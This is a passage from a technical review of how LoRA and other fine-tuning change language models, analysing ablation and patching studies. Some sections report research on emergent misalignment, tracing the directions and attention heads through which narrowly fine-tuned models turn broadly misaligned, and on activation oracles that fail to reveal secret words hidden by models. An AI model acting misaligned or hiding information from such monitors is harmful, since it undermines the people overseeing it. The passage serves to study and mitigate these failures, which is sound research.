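Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, tested the idea on a much larger scale, with rank-8 adapters on every linear matrix of 18 models. They split what an adapter adds at a matrix into a part that is the same for every input and a part that varies. If z is the input to the matrix and μ is its average over many prompts, then

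ΔWz = ΔWμ + ΔW(z − μ).

Suppose an adapter adds (5, 1) for one prompt and (5, −1) for another. The shared part is (5, 0), and the varying parts are (0, 1) and (0, −1). Gröger and colleagues ran one test that kept only the shared part at every adapted matrix and token, and another that kept only the varying part. In each test, they measured how much of the adapter's gain over the base model remained.

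| What the adapter was trained to do | Gain kept with only the shared part | Gain kept with the shared part removed |
|---|---:|---:|
| 17 knowledge and reasoning tasks | 85% | 61% |
| 4 traits, such as answering in French | 88% | 33% |
| 3 transformations, such as repeating the last word | 92% | 57% |
| A letter cipher | 84% | 33% |
| An arbitrary lookup table | 64% | 19% |

The results for transformations are the most surprising. When the task is to repeat the last word of a prompt, the correct answer changes with the prompt, yet the adapter could still achieve most of its effect by adding the same vectors each time. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the base model can already find and copy the last word, and that the adapter only has to put it into a state in which it does so.

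In the first four rows the two percentages add up to more than 100, so part of the gain can come from either component. The shared part is nearly sufficient there but not strictly necessary. On the 17 tasks, the gain left after removing the shared part also depends on the removal method. Projecting out the shared direction left 75% of the gain instead of 61%, and removing separately estimated averages for the last token and the earlier ones left 84%.

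The results also depend on which average is used. The figures in the table use the average input at the last token of the prompt. With an average over all prompt tokens, the shared part kept only 55% of the gain on traits. On the 17 tasks the order reversed, with the shared part alone keeping 70% and the adapter without it keeping 93%. The claim that most of the gain is constant therefore holds for the constant that the adapter adds at the last prompt token, where the model is about to answer.

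Gröger and colleagues also give a reason not to rely on high cosines alone. On the 17 tasks, the changes that a trained adapter made to the residual stream had an average cosine of 0.91 with their mean, compared with 0.84 for an untrained adapter with random weights. A model's activations share a large component across prompts, and any fixed matrix, trained or not, will turn that component into a shared output. The cosines near 1 that Wang and colleagues found may partly reflect the same effect, so their steering experiments are better evidence than their cosines.

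The most convincing evidence from Gröger and colleagues also comes from an intervention. They trained a "shift adapter", which adds one learned vector per layer to the residual stream at every token. Averaged over the 17 tasks and 18 models, its accuracy was 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the base models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the shift adapter has 43,008 trainable parameters, while the LoRA adapter has 9.2 million. The shift adapter's vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.64 with the shared part of a separately trained LoRA adapter, compared with 0.06 for the shared part of a random adapter.

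LoRA's low rank does not explain the result. When Gröger and colleagues trained the same matrices without a rank limit, the shared part made up slightly more of the update than it had with LoRA. On its own, it kept somewhat less of the gain, 69% on traits and 74% on transformations. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so they couldn't split its update the same way. They could only show that it moved the activations of different prompts in similar directions, which is the kind of evidence that the random adapters call into question.

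### One direction, every neuron

A behaviour produced by one vector per layer is not necessarily localised. The shift adapter acts in all 28 layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B and, like a rank-1 update, will generally shift the inputs of almost every MLP neuron it reaches.

The number of directions a change spans also depends on where one measures it. Suppose a fixed vector raises the inputs of three neurons by 1 each, and a neuron's output is its input if positive and zero otherwise. On one token the original inputs are (−2, 0.5, −0.5), so the outputs rise by (0, 1, 0.5). On another the original inputs are (3, −3, −0.5), so the outputs rise by (1, 0, 0.5). The change spans one direction before the nonlinear function and two after it. With thousands of neurons and many tokens, a change along one direction can spread across many within one block.

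A change confined to one attention head could also be high-dimensional, because a head can typically write along 64 or 128 directions. The success of steering vectors therefore shows that a few directions can be enough to produce a behaviour, but it doesn't show how many components are involved. This may still help someone who wants to undo a behaviour, since they can subtract a vector without finding the neurons that respond to it.

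### Where a constant vector falls short

The lookup table is the clearest exception among the behaviours that Gröger and colleagues tested. It assigns arbitrary answers to inputs, so the model can't have learned them in pretraining. The shared part of a LoRA adapter kept 76% of the gain with 100 entries, but only 14% with 500. The number of entries that shift adapters answered correctly peaked at a little over 200 and then fell as the tables grew. A rank-1 LoRA adapter answered about 95% of 500 entries correctly. Like a shift adapter, it writes along only one direction in each matrix, but it can vary the amount with the input. For new facts, being able to vary the amount seems to matter more than the number of directions.

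Skills that the base model has not yet acquired are another exception. Gröger and colleagues repeated their experiments on OLMo-2-7B checkpoints from different stages of pretraining, trying to make each one answer in 42 non-Latin scripts. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, a LoRA adapter succeeded in at least 40 scripts, a shift adapter in at most 8, and the LoRA adapter's shared part alone in none. After 105 billion tokens, the shared part alone succeeded in 37 to 40, and the shift adapter nearly matched LoRA. The same fine-tuning data therefore produced a constant shift in the later checkpoint and a more complex change in the earlier one.

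Mistral-7B does not fit the pattern well either. Across the traits and transformations together, its LoRA adapter kept 47% of the gain with only the shared part and 18% without it, so the adapter needed both the shared part and the rest. A shift adapter trained directly on Mistral-7B worked about as well as LoRA, so a constant vector was enough for the behaviour, but LoRA training had produced a different solution. Showing that a simple mechanism can produce a behaviour does not establish that a given fine-tuned model uses it.

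### Whether misaligned models share a direction

Research on emergent misalignment, the general misbehaviour that can follow narrow training, raises the same question across models. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) misaligned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by training rank-1 adapters on just nine layers with bad medical advice. They averaged a misaligned model's activations at one layer separately over misaligned and aligned answers, then subtracted the aligned average from the misaligned one. Adding the resulting direction to the original chat model's activations made it misaligned, and removing the direction from the misaligned model's activations largely restored aligned behaviour.

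Soligo and colleagues report that removing the direction also reduced misalignment in versions of the same model that they had fine-tuned on different datasets, with more adapters and higher ranks. But when they induced misalignment with a minimal rank-1 adapter, the direction the adapter wrote along had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the shared one. They found that the two directions had similar effects later in the model. In the terms used for components, the adapter's direction is part of the source, and the shared direction looks more like a mediator that several sources can act through. If so, finding the shared direction in two models would not mean that fine-tuning had made the same change in both.

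Researchers now disagree about how widely the misalignment direction is shared across training sets. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct on insecure code and another on bad medical advice. Removing the code model's direction from the medical model increased misalignment, while removing the medical model's own direction reduced it. A direction may therefore carry over between some training sets and not others.

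It is also uncertain what such a direction represents. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) points out that the direction may partly encode the content or style of the two sets of answers contrasted to find it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) shows how a superficial property can mislead. A few aligned examples at first seemed to erase misalignment almost at once, but most of that effect came from differences in answer length. With lengths equalised, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

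## Removing or keeping parts of the update

Once a comparison has shown what fine-tuning changed, an experimenter can remove some of the change and see whether the new behaviour survives. Lee (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications*, did this with Gemma-3-1b-it, a small chat model fine-tuned to answer questions about boiling water reactors. Lee fine-tuned it with a rank-8 LoRA adapter on the attention and MLP matrices. GPT-4o wrote 1,304 questions and answers from technical documents, and Lee kept 20% (about 260) for testing.

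Lee measured the average activation of each neuron in the last MLP block before and after fine-tuning, and picked the six neurons whose averages had changed most. Five had gone up and one had gone down. Lee set these neurons to zero, first one at a time and then all together. The scores below use BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences an answer shares with a reference answer.

| Model | BLEU | Gain left |
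|---|---:|---:|
| Base model | 0.027 | 0% |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.150 | 100% |
| Without neuron 890 | 0.150 | 100% |
| Without neuron 560 | 0.152 | 102% |
| Without neuron 1066 | 0.147 | 98% |
| Without all six | 0.139 | 91% |

Lee plots the scores for the other three neurons but doesn't state them. Silencing neuron 1066 alone, neuron 1086 alone or the whole group caused a statistically significant loss, but silencing any of the other four neurons alone did not. Lee concludes that the model's expertise is distributed across a circuit of neurons that act together.

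The six neurons could produce these scores without any such cooperation. If each of the three neurons without a stated score accounts for a loss of 0.003, as neuron 1066 does, the six separate effects add up to a loss of 0.010, close to the 0.011 measured for the group. Even if the neurons act independently, a statistical test would be more likely to detect the group's effect than that of one member. The experiment therefore supports the claim that more than one neuron is involved, but it doesn't show whether the neurons form a circuit.

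Silencing the six neurons also reveals little about where most of the new behaviour comes from, because 91% of the gain survived. Lee searched only the last MLP block because it is closest to the output. The rest of the gain could therefore depend on a few neurons elsewhere or on thousands. Lee reports no control that silences six randomly chosen neurons, so silencing any six might cause a similar 9% loss.

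Some of the gain may come from shorter answers rather than from learning about reactors. The base model's answers averaged 71.4 words and the fine-tuned model's 22.9, and BLEU gives low scores to long answers when the reference is short. Silencing the six neurons hardly affected answer length, so if much of the gain came from brevity, they could matter more for technical content than the 9% suggests. We can't tell from BLEU because, as Lee acknowledges, it doesn't measure factual accuracy.

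### What an ablation takes away

Lee's intervention acts on the output of the MLP block, after its second matrix. The six "neurons" are therefore coordinates of the vector that the block adds to the residual stream, not neurons in the block's wide layer, and the residual stream's axes are arbitrary. Setting one of these coordinates to zero removes the base model's own contribution along with the change from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had lowered one of the coordinates, and zeroing it might undo that change or push it further, depending on its original value.

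An experimenter can remove only what fine-tuning added by switching off part of the adapter. Setting B to zero for a chosen matrix leaves only the frozen weights there, while the rest of the adapter keeps working. Copying the base model's weights back into that matrix has the same effect. Cross-model patching instead leaves the weights unchanged and replaces a component's output with the same component's output in the base model.

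A matrix with a single entry shows how much these interventions can differ. Suppose the frozen weight is 3 and the update is 0.5. The input is 2 in the base model, but earlier adapters shift it to 2.2 in the fine-tuned model. The output is then 3 × 2 = 6 in the base model and 3.5 × 2.2 = 7.7 in the fine-tuned model.

| Intervention | New output | Amount removed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Set B to zero | 6.6 | 1.1 |
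| Restore the base model's output | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| Set the output to zero | 0.0 | 7.7 |

Setting B to zero removes the 1.1 that this matrix's update contributes. Restoring the base model's output also removes the 0.6 that came from earlier adapters. Setting the output to zero removes another 6 that was there before fine-tuning, so the model may fail because the base model already depended on this component.

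Switching off part of an adapter can also cause more damage than the loss of that part's own contribution. The remaining updates were trained alongside it, so removing it leaves a model that training never produced. That model may do worse than one trained without the part from the start.

### Layers and matrix types

Ward and colleagues switched off their rank-1 reasoning adapter one layer at a time. They also switched off each of its 448 single-matrix adapters in turn and used KL divergence to measure how far the model's output probabilities moved. Adapters on MLP matrices had much larger effects than those on attention matrices, even though there were only 192 MLP adapters and 256 attention adapters.

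The gate matrices had the strongest average effect. In this model's MLP blocks, two matrices read from the residual stream, and the gate matrix's output controls how much of the other matrix's output gets through. Even a rank-1 update to the gate can therefore raise or lower the activations of a whole block's neurons together.

Output probabilities can change without affecting whether the model solves a problem, so Ward and colleagues also ran their three benchmarks with whole groups of adapters turned off. Without the attention adapters, the model did worse than with the full adapter but better than the base model. Without the MLP adapters, it did badly on all three benchmarks, and worse than the base model on one of them.

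Switching off the MLP adapters leaves only the attention adapters on. On that one benchmark, the model therefore performed worse with the attention updates alone than with no update, yet removing them from the full adapter also lowered performance. The effect of the attention updates depended on the MLP updates, so no fixed share of the gain can be attributed to attention.

Ablation by layer can also locate a failure that fine-tuning has introduced. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on the activations of models that were hiding a secret word. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models with other secret words and 35% for oracles trained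 on models with the same secret word.

Simple classifiers could still detect the word inside the oracles that failed to name it. By ablating ranges of layers, Bersia and Gaintseva traced the failure to updates in the middle-to-late layers, around where the oracle turns what it has read into an answer. The failure could come from a few important heads in those layers or from many small changes across them.

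### Omitting and keeping attention updates

*The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (Perlman, Nijasure and Allan, 2026) is a more systematic study. It examines RankLLaMA, a version of Llama 2 7B fine-tuned to reorder candidate passages in web search so that the relevant ones come first. The fine-tuning used adapters on the attention and MLP matrices of all 32 layers.

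The ablations targeted single heads, single layers or windows of consecutive layers. An omit ablation tests whether the attention updates in the chosen place are necessary by returning the attention weights there to their base values and leaving all other updates on. A keep ablation tests whether those updates are sufficient by leaving them on and returning all other attention weights to their base values. The MLP adapters stayed on throughout.

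In the tests on layers and windows, the model ranked 100 passages for each of 50 queries, one relevant and 99 random. The main measure was NDCG, which here is 1 if the relevant passage comes first, 0.63 if second and 0.5 if third. The base model scored 0.199 and the fine-tuned model 0.911, a gain of 0.712. Changing a single head often left the ranking unchanged, so Perlman and colleagues also measured the gap between the relevant passage's score and the other passages' scores.

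Layers 10 to 18 stood out in both tests. Keeping the attention updates in a six-layer window from this region raised NDCG by more than 0.4 over the base model, over half the full gain. Omitting layers 13 to 18 did more damage than omitting any other six-layer window. Layer 29 also stood out in the single-layer tests.

The two tests agreed less well elsewhere. Many heads in layers 25 to 32 helped when kept alone, but omitting windows after about layer 20 generally did less harm than omitting earlier ones. Perlman and colleagues suggest that some regions are redundant, since updates there help on their own but omitting them from the full model does little harm, as happens when either of two units is enough.

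A ceiling in the score could produce a similar pattern. The full model nearly always ranks the relevant passage at or near the top, and most of the random alternatives are easy to reject. It could lose a useful update and still rank the passages correctly, while the base model starts at 0.199 and has plenty of room to improve. Testing with harder alternatives would help show whether an update is redundant or the current test is too easy to detect its loss.

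The results from keeping parts of the update also need a different baseline. Perlman and colleagues compare each result with the base model, which has no adapters. The MLP adapters stayed on in all of these tests, so the reported gain combines their effect with that of the kept attention updates. Keeping a single layer gave nearly the same improvement almost everywhere, and much of that improvement may have come from the MLP adapters. Comparing each result with a model that has only the MLP adapters on would show how much each attention region adds.

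Even with this problem, the middle layers were also relatively important in a second model, a version of RankLLaMA trained to rank whole documents. Its most important attention updates were in roughly layers 7 to 16. Keeping them recovered more than 70% of the gain, again with the MLP adapters on.

Perlman and colleagues then looked for a change in attention that might explain the middle layers' importance. Attention to rare words rose most in the windows where keeping the updates helped most, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Rare words help in search because they distinguish one passage from another, so the explanation is plausible. But neighbouring six-layer windows share five layers, so they provide much less independent evidence than the same number of non-overlapping windows would. Perlman and colleagues describe the link as correlational.

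Whether attention or MLP updates matter more also seems to depend on the task. Perlman and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nijasure and others in which attention updates improved ranking models more than MLP updates did. Ward and colleagues found the opposite for mathematical and scientific reasoning.

### Removing heads that training never changed

In *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, Jin, Deng and Wang (2026) studied a case where the exact source of the new behaviour is known. They gave models short programs such as K = apple, B = K, D = B, and asked for the value of D. Models that easily follow two or three such lines tend to fail on longer chains. In Qwen3-8B, a rank-8 adapter at the input to layer 14 raised accuracy on 24-line chains from 15.5% to 99%.

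This adapter acts directly on the residual stream and leaves every original weight unchanged. If h is the vector at one token position, the adapter replaces it with

sh + BAh,

where s is a learned number very close to 1. The adapter can't move information between tokens, so later attention heads must do the rest of the work. Jin and colleagues looked for heads that read from one line of a program to its parent line, the line that defines the variable it uses.

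They removed ten of these heads entirely and tested the adapted model on programs with two chains mixed together. The model had to choose between the two possible answers, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. As a control, they removed ten random heads from the same layers. They also removed eight heads that read further back than the parent line, with a separate random control. Each figure below comes from 150 programs.

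| Heads removed | 8-line chains | 12-line chains | 16-line chains |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 95% | 87% | 89% |
| Ten that read the parent line | 55% | 46% | 53% |
| Ten random | 94% | 79% | 83% |
| Eight that read further back | 79% | 68% | 65% |
| Eight random | 95% | 87% | 90% |

Removing the ten chosen heads reduced accuracy to about chance, while removing ten random heads from the same layers did not. Lee's experiment lacked this kind of control. These results do not show that the ten heads are sufficient. Heads that attend further back also contribute, and testing sufficiency would require keeping the chosen heads active while disabling the others.

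The ten heads are mediators, since their weights are the same before and after training. Removing them also removes any work they did for the base model. Jin and colleagues checked for this in Ouro-1.4B, a model that passes its activations through the same layers several times. Removing three heads that read parent lines lowered its accuracy on two-line chains from 91% to 75%, even with no adapter. At least in Ouro, the adapter relied on heads that already served a related function.

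Other heads in Ouro took on a new role without any change to their weights. Comparing weights would have missed all seven of the heads that read furthest back with the adapter, most of which had read no further than the parent line without it. With the adapter and four passes through the layers, Ouro could reliably follow chains of at least 24 lines. Removing these seven heads reduced that to 12, whereas removing heads chosen at random from the same layers left it at 22 or more in all 20 selections.

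Jin and colleagues also removed connections while leaving the heads in place. When they stopped each line from attending to its parent line in layers 14 to 22 of Qwen3-8B, accuracy on chains of six, eight and twelve lines fell to 53%, 48% and 55%. When they blocked the same connections in layers 23 to 29, accuracy stayed at 98% or higher. The model evidently needs these connections while working through the chain, but not afterwards.

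The effect also spreads beyond the adapter's own directions. Jin and colleagues removed the eight directions that BA can write along from later activations, and a probe could still identify which chain a line belonged to with nearly 95% accuracy. An update at a single point started a computation that used many existing heads and a larger part of the residual stream.

### MLP blocks without adapters

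The distinction between sources and mediators also affects claims about which type of component does most of the adapting. Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, trained adapters on Qwen2.5-0.5B using English instructions, Chinese instructions, programming tasks and a fourth general instruction set called Dolly. They adapted only the query, key and value matrices, known as Q, K and V. They then intervened on the output of each attention and MLP block in turn and calculated

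S = |p(full adapted model) − p(model with the block ablated)|,

where p is the probability of the token that the full adapted model considers most likely. MLP blocks accounted for 58.4% of the total score and attention blocks for 41.6%. The MLP share was similar for all four datasets, between 57.3% and 59.5%.

The adapters were applied only to attention, so every MLP block is a mediator, and counting only sources would put attention's share at 100%. The percentages also overlap. When a change begins in an attention block and reaches the output through an MLP block, ablating either block removes it, so it counts towards both totals.

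The main score may not measure adaptation very well. It compares the adapted model with a damaged version of itself, not with the base model, so a block that every sentence depends on will score highly even if fine-tuning had no effect on it.

Zuo and colleagues provide evidence that this happens. They zeroed the same blocks in the base model and compared the resulting layer scores with those from five adapters. The raw scores correlated at 0.935 to 0.975. The rankings agreed less closely, with rank correlations of 0.63 for the original adapter design and up to 0.89 for the others. Zuo and colleagues take this agreement as support for using the base model to choose which layers to adapt, but it also implies that the score largely reflects how important each layer already was.

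Zuo and colleagues ran a separate check that better isolates the adapter's effect. They recorded each block's output with the adapter off, then ran the adapted model and replaced one block's output with the recorded version, which leaves the base model's contribution in place. On three of the datasets, the MLP share was between 62.4% and 63.8%, and a second adapter with twice the rank gave similar figures.

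They compare these shares with a reference of 56.2% to 60.0% measured without LoRA. The reference must come from a different intervention, since replacing a base model's output with its own output would change nothing. The gap of about 4 to 6 percentage points is therefore hard to interpret. The replacement results support the claim that MLP blocks mediate a large part of the effect, but they are much weaker evidence that fine-tuning relies on MLP blocks more than the base model does.

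Zuo and colleagues switched off the Q, K and V adapters in attention separately, which does test which adapters produce the effect. The V adapters accounted for about 46% of the combined effect, and the Q and K adapters for about 27% each. On these datasets, changing V, which determines what a head copies, apparently mattered more than changing either Q or K alone, though Q and K together accounted for slightly more than half of the combined effect.

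### Whether tasks share important layers

Zuo and colleagues also asked whether different training data make different layers important. For each dataset, they took the seven highest-scoring of the model's 24 layers, then compared these sets using the Jaccard index. The average was 39.5%, which they describe as limited overlap and as evidence that which layers are important depends on the task.

That figure is well above chance. Two random sets of seven layers out of 24 would share 7 × 7/24, or about 2.04 layers on average. Their union would contain about 14 − 2.04 = 11.96 layers, giving an index of roughly 17%. Averaging the index over all pairs of sets gives 18%.

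The index varied a lot between pairs. It was 75% for the English and Chinese instruction datasets, which shared six of their seven layers. The lowest value was 27.3%, or three shared layers. Two random sets would share at least three layers about 32% of the time, so that much overlap in one pair would not be surprising. However, all four sets included the model's first three layers, and four random sets would be very unlikely to have any three layers in common.

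When Zuo and colleagues repeatedly chose seven layers in the base model using different samples of 30 prompts, the sets had an average index of 65.3%, even with the same task and no adapter. This is a more realistic upper reference point than 100%. The comparison isn't exact, because the earlier sets came from adapted models, but it suggests that sampling accounts for a good part of the apparent difference between tasks.

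The early layers may also appear in every set for reasons that have little to do with LoRA. The score largely follows importance in the base model, so those layers may score high because they are needed to process any text. Likewise, a layer may matter for code but not for Chinese because the inputs differ, even if the two adapters changed the model similarly. Repeating the comparison with the output-replacement scores would test this more directly.

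Zuo and colleagues still found the rankings useful for deciding where to train. In one run on Qwen2.5-1.5B, rank-16 adapters on 8 of 28 layers averaged 59.1% on eight common-sense benchmarks, compared with 56.9% for adapters on every layer. In repeated runs with several other models and settings, the average advantage ranged from about 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points.

These adapters were restricted to the chosen layers from the start of training, unlike the adapter in a keep ablation, so their success does not show that the full adapter's effect was concentrated there.

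The result also depends on the task and measure. In a 36-layer model trained on Chinese instructions, Zuo and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Adapting 12 chosen layers gave a perplexity of 12.32, compared with 16.42 for 12 random layers and 5.75 for all 36. The choice of layers made a considerable difference, but 12 were far from enough to match the full adapter, and perplexity kept falling as the researchers added more.

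## Swapping activations, weights and caches between the two models

Cross-model patching runs the base and fine-tuned models on the same text and copies a component's output from one into the other. Copying the base model's output into the fine-tuned model tests whether the new behaviour depends on what training changed in that output. The reverse swap tests whether the fine-tuned output is sufficient to produce the behaviour in the base model.

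Unlike zero or mean ablation, a cross-model swap adds or removes only the difference between the two models, and it needs no second prompt. Both models receive the same input, so any difference in their activations must come from the weights. If fine-tuning changed nothing up to and including a component, swapping that component's output has no effect.

### Activations in an unfamiliar model

The main hazard is that the model receiving a transplanted activation would never have produced it. Suppose two heads each output 0 in the base model and 1 in the fine-tuned model. A later neuron subtracts the second output from the first and fires if the result is positive. It does not fire in either model, since 0 − 0 and 1 − 1 are both zero. Moving only the first head's output into the base model gives 1 − 0 = 1, so the neuron fires, and any effect it has on the answer is an artefact of the experiment.

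*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention often push activations outside the range a network normally produces. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites work by Vaidyanathan and others showing that patching results include interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the original and replacement activations. Light fine-tuning should keep that distance small, so swaps are probably more reliable after a short LoRA run than after heavy training.

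Researchers also have to choose how much to swap. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) swapped the hidden states of a whole layer between a base model and one fine-tuned on human preferences, then measured how strongly the model favoured the answers people had preferred. Replacing the complete residual stream at every token creates a hybrid that uses one model's layers up to that point and the other model's layers after it. A large effect at layer 15 could therefore come from changes in any of the first 15 layers.

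A swap can also cover only part of the residual stream. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) replaced the base model's activations at layer 18 only along the main directions in which the two models differed. With 16 directions, the base model reached about 91% to 94% of the fine-tuned model's total performance. The base model already had an accuracy of 36.3%, so the swap recovered a smaller share of the gain from fine-tuning. The result is still good evidence that the change at this layer needs few directions, but it doesn't show which components produced them.

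### An old circuit with better parts

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced cross-model patching to study how models keep track of objects. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, such as an apple in Box F and a computer in Box Q, and ends with "Box F contains the". LLaMA-7B gives the right object 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing.

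Fine-tuning the base model only on synthetic arithmetic problems still raises its score to 82%, both with LoRA (Goat-7B) and with full fine-tuning (FLoat-7B). A third model, Vicuna-7B, was fine-tuned on user conversations and barely improved.

Prakash and colleagues first searched for the circuit in LLaMA-7B and identified 72 attention heads. They then kept the same 72 heads in each fine-tuned model, replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages, and left the MLP blocks unchanged.

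| Model | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads | Faithfulness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA-7B | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored about zero. The old circuit therefore still works after fine-tuning, and in the arithmetic models it outperforms the whole base model.

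The faithfulness scores look less impressive as a measure of what fine-tuning added. The old heads account for 7 of the 16 points Goat gained over LLaMA, and 6 of 16 in FLoat, so more than half of the improvement needs other heads. When Prakash and colleagues searched the two arithmetic models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the old one. Even if these circuits kept all 72 old heads, their Jaccard index with the original would be only 0.41.

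Some of the heads detect where in the list the requested box appears, others carry that position to the end of the prompt, and a third group uses it to fetch the object. Patching between different prompts within each model showed that these groups had the same roles before and after fine-tuning.

Cross-model patching then tested which step fine-tuning had improved. Putting the outputs of the fetching heads from Goat or FLoat into LLaMA alone raised its accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model. Putting in the outputs of the heads that carry the position also helped considerably. LLaMA could use the transplanted activations, which might not have worked if fine-tuning had changed how the models encode this information.

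This is good evidence that the fine-tuned models use the old method more effectively, but weaker evidence about where in the model training produced the improvement. The fetching heads act late and write almost directly to the output, so their activations reflect every earlier improvement. Prakash and colleagues suspect that both the extra heads and better encoding in the shared ones contribute. They caution that they studied one task and three fine-tuned models.

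Single heads usually recover much less. In an informal experiment, Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version had to rephrase the adjective in a sentence about a quick fox. The instruction-tuned model favoured "swift" over "quick", while the base model slightly favoured repeating "quick". Moving one head in layer 30 into the base model closed about 20% of the gap between the models, and the next best head closed about 6%. The experiment used only one sentence form and did not test heads in combination, so the rest of the gap could depend on a few heads working together or on many small effects.

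### Copying weights instead of activations

Sun and colleagues use weight patching to find candidate sources. They copy a component's fine-tuned weights into the base model and score the component by how far this moves the model towards a direction associated with following an instruction.

They chose that direction by computing one for each layer, adding each to the base model and keeping the one that best restored instruction-following. The best directions came from the middle to late layers.

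Suppose the similarity to the chosen direction is 0.2 in the base model, 0.6 in the fine-tuned model and 0.3 after the transplant. The component has closed a quarter of the gap, so its score is 0.25.

Testing every neuron this way is slow, so Sun and colleagues use a faster approximation. They multiply the change in each of a component's weights by a gradient, which estimates how sensitive the similarity is to that weight, and add up the results. They compared the top components under the exact and approximate methods, averaged over six instructions.

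| Model | Agreement on the top 20 heads | Agreement on the top 1,000 neurons | Exact test of neurons | Approximate test of neurons |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66% | 80% | 25 hours | 6 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 53% | 5.6 days | 5 seconds |
| Llama-2-13B | 66% | 49% | 20 days | 28 seconds |

In the largest model, about half of the top neurons under the approximation would not be on the exact list. A list from the approximation alone would therefore be unreliable, but the method is useful for choosing candidates to test properly, as Sun and colleagues recommend.

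They then compared weight swaps with activation swaps, using the same prompts and the same target direction. Their main example was an instruction to answer entirely in capital letters. Attention heads in the middle layers and neurons near them scored highest with activation swaps, while neurons in much shallower layers scored highest with weight swaps. The two sets of top-scoring components had little overlap.

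Both lists can be right, because a middle-layer head may carry a strong signal that began in earlier neurons. Sun and colleagues tested this by removing and restoring groups of components. Performance dropped badly when they removed a few of the heads that activation swaps had ranked highly, but restoring those heads alone in the base model recovered little. Removing the shallow neurons from the weight-based list did more damage, and restoring them recovered much more. These results fit the idea that the neurons start the signal and the heads pass it on.

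Among the later components, which turn the signal into text, neurons again did better than heads in the restoration test. Sun and colleagues found a similar division of labour across the six instructions.

To check the link between the shallow neurons and the middle-layer heads, the researchers took the 20 heads that activation swaps ranked highest and traced which neurons fed into them. On average, about 35% of these neurons were among those that weight patching had found directly. This overlap supports the link, but some overlap was likely anyway because both methods measure progress towards the same direction.

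The shallow neurons also seem to work collectively. Removing a fairly small set of them made performance collapse suddenly, although no single neuron explained the behaviour. Removing later neurons caused a more gradual decline.

The results are harder to classify as localised or distributed. Copying the top 5% of components into the base model restored a substantial part of its ability to follow the six instructions, but 5% of the MLP neurons in Llama-3.2-3B is more than 11,000 neurons. Which neurons mattered also depended on the instruction. When Sun and colleagues restored 2,000 upstream neurons selected for one instruction, that instruction usually benefited most.

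The choice of tasks may favour a tidy result. Sun and colleagues used six instructions from a larger benchmark because the others gave directions too weak for reliable analysis. Behaviours that a single direction captures poorly might be organised differently, and this method could not have detected this.

### Five heads in three misaligned models

The evidence about misalignment directions does not show whether models with similar directions also use the same components. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* examined this question in three LoRA fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one trained on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous recommendations for extreme sports. The adapters covered both attention and MLP matrices.

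For each model, the experimenters moved one head's output at a time into the base model and measured how far this shifted the activations at layer 23 towards that model's misalignment direction. They did this for all 368 heads in the earlier layers and kept the five with the largest effect. Three heads were in the top five for all three models, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18.

If each top five had been chosen at random, the expected number of heads common to all three would be less than 0.001. Chance therefore doesn't plausibly explain the overlap, but the procedure may account for some of it. The experimenters estimated all three directions from the same 50 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers, which the medical model had written. Part of each direction could reflect how any version of Qwen processes those texts. Ranking the heads of a harmless fine-tune by the same method would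 show how much overlap this produces.

The next experiment did not depend on the ranking being correct. While each model wrote answers, the experimenters replaced the outputs of its five selected heads with the outputs of the same heads in the base model, given the same text so far. For comparison, they repeated this with ten random sets of heads that matched the selected set in the number of heads per layer. A separate language model judged how many answers were misaligned but still coherent.

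| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers, unchanged | Five selected heads restored to base | Five random heads restored to base |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

In each model, the selected heads reduced misalignment more than any of the ten random sets did. The number of coherent answers did not fall, so the models weren't simply breaking down. These results make it very likely that the selected heads matter.

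The effect is weaker for the medical model. Replacing random heads lowered its rate by 5.4 points, about a third of the 16-point drop from replacing the selected heads. The 95% interval for the difference between selected and random heads runs from 1.7 to 20.2 points. The difference is clearly large for the other two models.

The three shared heads also seem to do similar things in the three models. The experimenters took these heads' outputs from one misaligned model and put them into another. They measured how much this restored the second model's preference for fixed misaligned answers, compared with using the base model's outputs. The transplanted outputs had 59% to 119% of the effect of the model's own. The experiment tested only preferences between fixed answers, so the heads might be less interchangeable when the models write freely.

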